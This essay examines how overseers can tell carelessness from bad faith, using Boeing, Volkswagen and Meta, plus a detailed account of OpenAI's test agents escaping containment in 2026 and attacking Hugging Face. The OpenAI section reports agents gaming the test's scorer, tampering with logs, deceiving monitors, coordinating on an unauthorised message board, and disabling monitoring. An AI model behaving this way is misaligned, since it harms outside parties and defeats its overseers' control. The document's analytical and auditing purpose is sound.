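Another fault resembles the mixed case. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional extra. Boeing planned to fix this in a later software update, and told the regulator and airlines only after the first crash. The company said that the alert was not necessary for safe flight and that senior leaders had not known about the problem. The engineers' silence was careless if they believed the alert was unnecessary, but it was bad faith if they kept quiet because they feared the regulator's reaction.

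In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States through two technical pilots who dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot training requirements. Boeing admitted that the two learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, and that they did not correct the record. The group then removed MCAS from its report, and the manuals for US airlines also left it out. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, and prosecutors deferred the case.

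Several of the signs were present:

- In a message from November 2016, one of the pilots told the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If the message means what prosecutors thought, it dates the change from an honest mistake to concealment.
- Boeing stood to gain, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.
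- Prosecutors also complained that Boeing's response had frustrated their investigation for its first six months.

Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the wider use of MCAS, which counts against a company-wide plan to hide it. Prosecutors tried only one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that engineers had not kept him informed and that his message described a malfunctioning simulator, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal is compatible with Boeing's admission, because it means only that prosecutors did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But it shows how much the meaning of even an apparently plain record depends on context.

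In May 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed the case that November at the authorities' request, although he disagreed with them. As a result, no jury reached a verdict on the charge against the company.

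The families' lawsuits did not settle the matter either, because Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, in an agreement under which the families gave up punitive damages, and juries had only to decide on compensation. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that the family of a United Nations engineer won $29 million. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the case as the third to go before an Illinois federal jury. Investors separately accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that they lost the right to sue as a class in July 2026. That ruling was about the form of the lawsuit and does not establish whether Boeing's statements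 were honest.

### Why the difference matters to people

People seem to dislike betrayal itself, in addition to the harm it does them. This is one reason to spend years working out whether a firm was careless or dishonest, even when the deaths are the same either way.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this with 145 students. Each decision-maker could take a certain $10 or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, another participant chose whether to give both players $15 or keep $22 and leave the decision-maker $8. In two other versions, a draw of marbles determined the outcome. The experimenters asked each decision-maker for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would gamble. Someone who cared only about the average payout would accept any chance above 2 in 7, or about 29%.

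| Who or what decides | Decision-makers | Average chance demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 31 | 54% |
| Marbles, with a second participant who receives the same payoffs as in the trust game | 29 | 32% |
| Marbles, with no second participant | 25 | 37% |

The middle row makes envy an unlikely explanation, because there too the other participant got $22 whenever the decision-maker got $8. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that betrayal carries a cost of its own. Its size can be estimated by adding an extra loss of *b* dollars to the bad outcome and finding the value at which the gamble is worth exactly $10:

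10 = 15*p* + (8 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.54, *b* is about $3.90, compared with 35 cents when *p* is 0.32. The conversion is rough because it ignores any general dislike of risk, but it suggests that losing $2 through another person's choice felt almost three times as bad as losing the money alone. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, also generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance.

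Broken contracts can provoke a similar reaction. *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) reports three experiments that examined betrayal, inequity and intention separately. People who saw a breach as exploitation became angry and wanted to retaliate even if doing so left them worse off. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that such feelings may be part of why the law treats intentional and accidental wrongs differently. For example, the parties to a contract can agree to exclude liability for accidents but not for intentional harm.

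Later experiments have not always found betrayal aversion. In one by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), described in *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), participants chose between keeping $5 and risking it for $10. When the chance of winning was 46%, 54.3% took the risk with a person but only 28.6% with an equivalent lottery. At 80% there was no significant difference. The result may differ from the original because participants made an actual choice instead of stating the odds they would require, and people may be reluctant to show distrust openly. Refusing also left the other player with nothing. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi cite a brain-imaging study that supports the original finding, in which participants trusted a computer 63% of the time and a human 49%, although men accounted for most of the gap.

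Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, raised a deeper objection. Participants in the 2004 trust game did not know how many of the others were trustworthy, and people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Li and colleagues measured attitudes to unknown odds using bets on a card from an unknown deck, on a partner's choice of snack, and on a partner's choice in a trust game. Participants were no more averse to betting on the partner's trustworthiness than on the snack, and less averse to either than to betting on the card, but they found it harder to tell likely from unlikely outcomes in the trust game. Together, the studies leave it uncertain how much fear of betrayal changes what people choose beforehand, and they do not show that people are indifferent after someone has deceived them.

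People may even feel betrayed by an object. In an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003), which Sunstein describes, participants chose between two equally priced cars. Drivers of the first had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. In 10,000 such crashes, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second, but more than two-thirds of participants chose the first. They understood the numbers, because when the choice was only between a 2% and a 1.01% risk, people preferred the smaller one. Similar experiments involved vaccines and smoke alarms.

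Sunstein considers this a mistake because people are applying a sensible rule against rewarding betrayal to a product that has no loyalties. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply in *betrayal aversion is reasonable* that avoiding such products may be reasonable. Either way, an airbag cannot betray anyone as a person can, and Duenser and Douglas (2023) make the same point about technology in general in *Who to Trust, How and Why*.

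Public anger is weak evidence of bad faith. A chatbot marketed as protecting patients is likely to cause outrage if it recommends a dangerous dose, even if its developer tested it well and hid nothing. A firm that successfully conceals a fault, meanwhile, will provoke no anger. An overseer can treat an outcry as a reason to investigate, but still has to check the firm's records for evidence of bad faith.

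### Whether a company can intend anything

Bad faith requires knowledge, and a sceptic may object that a company cannot know anything because it has no mind. Its employees hold scattered pieces of information, and perhaps nobody has put them together. On this view, calling the company dishonest is a figure of speech, and the overseer should judge only individuals or only the system.

Legal systems differ in how they attribute crimes to companies. US federal courts generally attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule that dates from a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway. This rule allowed prosecutors to charge Boeing over the conduct of two technical pilots. English law traditionally required guilt on the part of a company's "directing mind", roughly its top management, which made large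 firms difficult to convict. A 2023 Act extended the test to senior managers for economic crimes such as fraud. Australia's federal criminal code also allows a court to consider whether the corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

US appeals courts have disagreed about whether a firm knows everything its employees know between them. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals, one court let the jury add together what different employees knew. In 2010 another court rejected this method of proving that the contractor SAIC had knowingly submitted false claims. The second decision fits the classification here better, because if one employee knows about a fault and another, unaware of it, writes the brochure, the firm has been careless with its information but nobody has lied.

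Philosophers have gone further and argued that some intentions belong to the company itself. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's decision procedures turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision, made for corporate reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), added that a group's judgment can differ from that of most of its members. For example, three directors might have to decide whether the X-ray program is ready for sale, which requires both adequate tests and a passing result.

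| Director | Were the tests adequate? | Did the program pass? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each requirement separately, that procedure will lead it to announce that the program is ready, although two of the three directors believe it is not. Hawley could still reply that this makes the company a complicated mechanism, not a liar, and the example gives her some support because all three directors may have voted honestly.

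An overseer can identify bad faith without settling that dispute, by finding a person who knew the statement was false and then asking whether the firm authorised that person to make it, rewarded the deception, or left it uncorrected after managers found out. This also guards against a habit Sunstein describes, of punishing a corporation as if it were a person without considering that a fine may lead to lower wages, higher prices or lost jobs. If one salesman lied against instructions and his managers promptly told the hospital, the case against him is much stronger than the case against the firm.

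The same approach works when a company's own chatbot makes the false statement. Suppose it invents a safety certificate while answering a buyer's question. No employee has lied, and the error may be technical or careless. If managers read the transcript and leave the chatbot running because the claim helps sales, the firm is acting in bad faith from then on.

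## A worked case: OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. These agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

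The incident raised doubts about the agents, how carefully OpenAI tested them, and how honest it was afterwards. California has sued, but no court has yet decided the case, and most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

### What OpenAI knew and what it said

The middle column of the table below relies mainly on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, after 15 states told it to preserve its records. The right-hand column draws on the statement OpenAI (2026) issued on 21 July and updated twice. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Hugging Face's disclosure. Some of the later dates come from two Fortune reports, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) and *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

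| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No announcement |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents taking the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | No announcement |
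| 5–7 July | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service that the agents used. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July | No announcement, though OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing | No announcement |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent but did not know which model was behind it |
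| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to investigate. They connected their agents to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face | No announcement |
| 21 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI said its models were responsible. It did not mention the events of late May, 27 June or 5 July |
| 24 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI promised a technical report, a day after its president avoided journalists' questions |
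| 28–29 July | Staff had found a few other cases of agents using outsiders' accounts | OpenAI disclosed those cases, corrected its description of one model and named its outside investigators |
| 5 August | The investigation continued | OpenAI described the message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI had completed its technical report | OpenAI published the report, including the earlier warnings. The outside investigators published theirs |

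The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

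Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs, but gained nothing from this effort. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

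OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the three earlier warnings and everything OpenAI said in public. The investigators' findings are therefore good evidence about the agents, but an overseer needs other sources to learn what OpenAI's managers knew.

### What the states asked for and alleged

On 3 August the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

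That phrase combines two failures with different remedies. If OpenAI was unable to contain its agents, it needed to stop testing them until it had better containment. If it was unwilling, new containment would give no one reason to believe its next assurance, and the states would need its internal records and employees who felt free to speak. The attorneys general asked for both remedies. They demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it ran them safely, preserve 11 categories of records, and protect whistleblowers. The records included any internal review of the incident and anything related to OpenAI's public statements about it.

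The letter relied on press reports and accused OpenAI only of possible breaches of the law. Alabama, which had signed the letter, and Delaware opened their own inquiries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

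California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI recklessly tested models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed his investigation. Bonta makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, explains that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

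OpenAI faces many other lawsuits, but their number is little evidence of how strong this one is. Eight states sued the company on 14 October, including six that had signed the August letter. But Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' accusations echo claims they had recently settled with the social media company Meta.

### OpenAI's reply

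OpenAI responded to California's suit through the press, saying it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, and created a framework for finding and disclosing further cases. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, but complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

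The technical report is evidence of candour, because OpenAI disclosed that staff had seen warning signs in late May and that others had let the test continue in June. A firm trying to conceal what happened would have wanted to leave those facts out. However, Reuters had already reported some warning signs in July, and the states had demanded the records, so OpenAI may have expected the rest to come out anyway.

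The point about other laboratories has some support. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers in November, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports about models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to those reports, one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data. If agents from different firms misbehave in similar ways, the cause is probably partly how developers build such models, and not only one firm's negligence.

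A shared problem can also count against OpenAI, because each laboratory should prepare for a risk that all of them know about. But the nonprofits cite news reports from September and October, which do little to establish what OpenAI should have expected in June. The reports also have no bearing on whether OpenAI's public statements were honest.

### The models and the test environment

The public record contains clear evidence of a system fault in the models. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The training also reinforced the cheating. During the test, some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

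The choice of test made this worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, then gave it problems that may have been unsolvable and no safe way to give up. That looks like a mistake in designing the test, which is a matter of care, although OpenAI may not have foreseen how far the agents would go.

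The agents also tried to deceive the scoring program. California treats the fact that OpenAI's models deceived their monitors as part of the case against the firm, but this is evidence of the firm's bad faith only if people there knew about the behaviour and misled others about it.

The failure of the test environment is harder to classify. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. If so, the first escape in May was technical unreliability. But the 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was secure. The validation record would settle this if it is dated and lists the attacks OpenAI tried. An overseer would also want to know whether the testers used agents as capable as those the environment had to hold.

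California further alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards. OpenAI agrees that it ran the models without some of the protections in its commercial products, to measure the most they could do. It disclosed this on 21 July, so the removal is not evidence of deception. But OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Without those protections, safety depended heavily on the test environment, and any sign that agents were escaping it deserved a prompt response.

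### The missed warnings

The argument that OpenAI was careless is strongest here, and the company has conceded part of it. In the blog post that accompanied its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The report has "could" in place of "should", and only "should" implies that staff fell short of what their job required.

On 27 June the responders already knew that the suspicious activity came from agents taking the hacking test, and that those agents were using an improvised message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. On 5 July other responders found the administrator-level compromise, yet testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. In OpenAI's defence, its staff had blocked the known route, and the agents found a new one. But the leaders handling the July response had not grasped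 the importance of the message board, which colleagues had seen in late May.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI made them better at spotting this kind of behaviour during its investigation. Running the early July version on the saved records would be a fairer test. Even if that version had missed the attack, OpenAI would still have to explain why it left such capable agents unmonitored while their usual safeguards were off.

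California goes further and alleges recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway without good reason. This is worse than an oversight, but it need not involve deception or a broken promise, so on the definitions used here it is a grave form of carelessness. Bonta's wording leaves open whether OpenAI saw the risk. In the complaint, he writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. By 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he was writing in his newsletter that it had "disregarded red flags", which implies that OpenAI had noticed them.

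According to OpenAI, a team saw the message board in May, on-call staff learned of it in June, and leaders did not understand its significance in July. If so, OpenAI was careless with scattered information, but nobody necessarily acted in bad faith. The record does not show wilful blindness either, since the responders investigated the June alert.

Internal records could change that assessment, especially the late-May team's report and its list of recipients, the written advice of 27 June, and the approval to resume testing on 7 July. If the person who gave that approval had read the earlier reports and understood that the agents were likely to escape again, the charge of recklessness would be much stronger. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so pressure to launch a product is not an obvious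 motive. A message in which a manager refused to stop the tests because of a deadline would be better evidence than a general claim about culture.

Reuters' sources also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had become disconnected. If agents disconnected them, this is another fault in the models, but if employees did it to save time, it is evidence about the firm. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This makes it plausible that agents were responsible in the cases Reuters described, but does not prove it. Access logs would show whose account made each change.

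California's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies remains an allegation. OpenAI had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, and says it is now making clearer who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The version of that plan in force on 27 June would show whether on-call staff had a duty to stop the test or pass the alert to someone senior. Staff who misunderstood an unclear rule would have been careless, while managers who knowingly broke a rule that OpenAI had publicly promised to follow would have acted in bad faith.

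### The public statements

California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public before the attack by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The record gives reason to doubt any such promise, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover these tests and its security team missed the break-in as it happened. But an inaccurate promise is not always dishonest. To judge honesty, an overseer would need the exact wording and date of each promise and the messages in which staff approved it. Staff could have sincerely believed a promise made in early May. If OpenAI repeated it in July, the approval messages would show whether they had heard about the escapes by then.

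OpenAI's first statement about the attack, on 21 July, raises a similar problem. It described the company's tests as running "in a highly isolated environment" but did not mention that agents had reached the internet in May or that responders had found a serious compromise on 5 July. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the environment had never failed before. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary, and whoever wrote the statement may not have connected the earlier events with the attack. The drafts would be the best evidence of how the omission happened. It was deceptive if someone removed a mention of the July compromise from an early draft to protect the firm's reputation, but careless if no one involved in the drafting had heard of the earlier events.

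There is also a dispute about who discovered the attack. OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", right after describing how its models got into Hugging Face's servers. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report does not fully support either version. OpenAI's internal alert came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the intruders and announced the attack. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the two companies connected it to the attack the next day by comparing evidence.

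OpenAI's sentence is therefore accurate about its own systems but misleading about the attack, although the statement's next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its side. The messages the two companies exchanged from 17 to 20 July would settle the order of events. Hugging Face should have copies, so an overseer could request them from both companies and check whether OpenAI's set is complete.

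OpenAI first called the main model a "pre-release model", which suggests a coming product, but a week later corrected this, saying that it was a research prototype and "was never intended for public release". The second description is more reassuring to customers, so it is worth checking against planning documents from before the attack. OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In its technical report, it disclosed that a research model related to Astra, its next commercial model, had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This does not contradict the earlier statement, because the research model was separate from Astra and did not attack Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra would have wanted to know about it.

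### The dispute over California's investigation

The allegation of obstruction has the least public evidence on either side. Bonta says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it cooperated.

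The figure of 80 does not necessarily mean that OpenAI misled the public in July, when it spoke of only a small number of further cases. It was then describing agents that had used other people's accounts on outside services, whereas losing control during a test could include agents that never left OpenAI's systems. The count may also have grown as the investigation continued. Readers would need to know how OpenAI defined a loss of control, and when it identified each case, to tell whether the two statements conflict. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 itself, so it was not hiding the existence of these incidents from the state, even if it withheld the details.

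OpenAI could have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as unrepaired software flaws or other companies' confidential information. It could also claim legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential work with lawyers, because its lawyers hired some of the outside experts who investigated the attack. None of these reasons would justify withholding a plain list of incidents with their dates. The subpoenas, OpenAI's written objections and a list of the documents it withheld would show what it refused to hand over and why. A judge could then read disputed documents in private. If OpenAI had a complete list of incidents and told the state that no such list existed, that would be bad faith, even if every incident had been an accident.

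## Testing a system when the developer may be cheating

California and OpenAI are arguing over records that only OpenAI holds. An overseer who tests a system directly relies less on what the firm says about it, but only if the firm cannot influence the result. The calculation is simplest when the developer is honest.

### Testing an honest developer's system

Suppose the hospital asks its medicines chatbot 3,000 questions from patients, and its pharmacists find no dangerous answers. The chatbot may still give one occasionally. By the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means below 0.1%.

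The rule follows from the chance of *n* safe answers in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the chatbot fails each question with probability *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So a chatbot that failed 0.1% of the time would answer 3,000 questions without a failure in only about one run in 20, and a worse chatbot would do so less often.

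A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could give ten dangerous answers daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Even an honest tester can break the rule's assumptions. If the 3,000 questions are really 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, the trials are not independent and the true limit may be closer to 3%. If the pharmacists overlook half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The tester also has to report every run. Someone who runs the test 20 times on a chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to advertise.

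Above all, the tested system and the test conditions must match those in use. A dishonest developer can violate this requirement by giving testers a safer version of the chatbot and patients a cheaper one. The 3,000 clean answers then put an upper limit on the failure rate of the testers' version only, and even three million tests would only measure that version more precisely. The developer may not need a second model, since a few lines of code could detect the testers' account and send its answers through an extra filter.

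### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software ran the full pollution controls only during official emissions tests. These tests were easy to recognise because the car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected them from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

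In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the Volkswagens' high emissions on road driving in general.

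The researchers were not looking for cheating, and their results did not prove it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it gave an explanation. The road tests revealed a difference in behaviour, but the regulators learned the reason because they controlled an approval that Volkswagen needed.

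### Meta's scam advertisements

A firm can also cheat by preparing for the tests it expects. Anyone can search for Facebook and Instagram advertisements in Meta's Ad Library. Reuters (2025) reported, from internal Meta documents, that Japanese regulators were using these searches to judge how well the company removed scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam advertisements, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. By the end they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and none in the last four days.

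According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity, but Japan did not. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries. Its spokesperson said the searches were not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that users' reports of scams had halved in the past year.

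Suppose that 10,000 scam advertisements were running on Meta's platforms and the regulators' usual searches would have found 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would protect people from them, as Meta says, but the searches would then find none, although 95% of the scams were still running. A regulator could check for this by also searching for words that nobody had searched for before. If Meta had cleaned up its platforms generally, the number of scams found should fall about as much in the new searches as in the usual ones.

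### Hiding a gap by changing two answers

A firm that knows the test questions may have to change very few answers to pass. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) introduce the problem with the Meta case and work out the numbers for a fairness audit. The audit compares the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision, and the firm passes if the difference is within a set limit.

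Suppose a regulator sends a lender 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows the groups' approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The lender's program approves 120 applicants from the first group (60%) and 98 from the second (49%), an 11-point gap, so it should fail. If the lender changes two of the second group's refusals to approvals in the results it reports, that group's rate rises to 50%, and the lender passes and can keep using the unfair program for real customers.

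In general, the number of answers that must change is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200 = 2. Cheating is easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to the second group, changing one answer would move its rate by 2.5 points, which would be enough.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include check queries, questions to which it already knows the program's real answer. It might have got those answers by applying as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one changed answer as:

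P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of queries in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the firm changes, *k* is the number of check queries, and *q* is the probability that the firm cannot tell a check query from the others. Each check query therefore exposes the cheating with probability *qm*/*n*, and the firm goes undetected only if all *k* fail.

| Answers changed out of 400 | 5 check queries | 20 check queries | 100 check queries |
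|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 12% | 40% | 92% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |

*Chance of detection if the firm cannot recognise any check query (q = 1)*

With 20 check queries, the auditor would catch the lender's two changes only about 10% of the time, compared with 88% for 40 changes. If the lender could recognise half of the check queries, the chance of catching 40 changes would fall to 64%. If it could recognise all of them, it would not change those answers, and the auditor would catch nothing.

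### Hiding the audit queries

Collecting real answers for 100 check queries may be expensive, so Godinot and colleagues propose a way to force a cheating firm to change more answers instead. The auditor and the lender first agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000 with 1,000 from each group. The lender's program decides all of them, and the lender sends the auditor a cryptographic code that commits the lender to those decisions. The auditor then draws 400 at random and reads only those decisions, using private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second.

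To remove one point from the gap in the whole set, the lender would have to change 10 answers instead of 2. That alone doesn't help the auditor, because 10 in 2,000 is the same proportion as 2 in 400, so a check query is no more likely to hit a changed answer. The advantage comes from the random draw. If the lender reduces the gap in the whole set to exactly 10 points, about half of all possible samples will show a larger gap and the lender will fail. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap further. Godinot and colleagues prove that this margin below the limit is enough:

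margin = √(2 ln(4/*δ*) ÷ *n*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *δ* is the chance of failure that the lender will accept, and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the sample. For a 5% chance of failure and 200 people in each group, the margin is about 21 points. The lender's gap is only 11 points, so the most it can do is erase the gap, which takes 110 changes. Twenty check queries would catch at least one of those changes about 68% of the time.

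That result describes a very cautious cheat, because the proof shows that the margin is sufficient, but the lender may not need all of it. By a standard statistical approximation, a little over 80 changes would give this lender a 95% chance of passing, and 20 check queries would catch the changes somewhat more than half the time. The lender could also make only 10 changes and accept failing about half of its audits. Either way, its odds are much worse than when it knew the 400 questions.

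Godinot and colleagues simulated such audits, in which a firm tried to hide half of its gap, using real data on credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. When the audit compared racial groups in the reoffending data, hiding the queries raised the number of changes from 39 to 156 and, with 20 check queries, raised the chance of detection from 37% to 60%. The method did little for the hate-speech data, where the audit compared languages. The gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the set, so even with 50 check queries the method raised the chance of detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

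In the simulations, the chance of detection often roughly doubled, but this probably overstates the benefit. The figures for ordinary audits count the changes needed to hide half the gap, while those for hidden audits match the number needed to erase all of it. Godinot and colleagues say they assumed complete erasure wherever the margin was larger than the limit. A firm willing to accept more risk would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

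The method also has limits that better arithmetic would not remove. The lender sees all 2,000 applications, so without check queries it could invent a fair set of decisions for all of them. If the applications do not resemble those of the lender's real customers, passing the test is weak evidence of how the lender treats those customers. A chatbot may word its answer to the same question differently each time, so an auditor would have to decide whether a different answer is a sign of tampering or ordinary variation.

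### Surprise tests, ordinary accounts and internal access

An unannounced test gives a developer no time to prepare. But the developer of an online system can automate its response, so surprise helps little if the test comes from a known account or repeats published questions. Meta's staff didn't need to be warned of any particular search because they had already worked out what the regulators were likely to look for.

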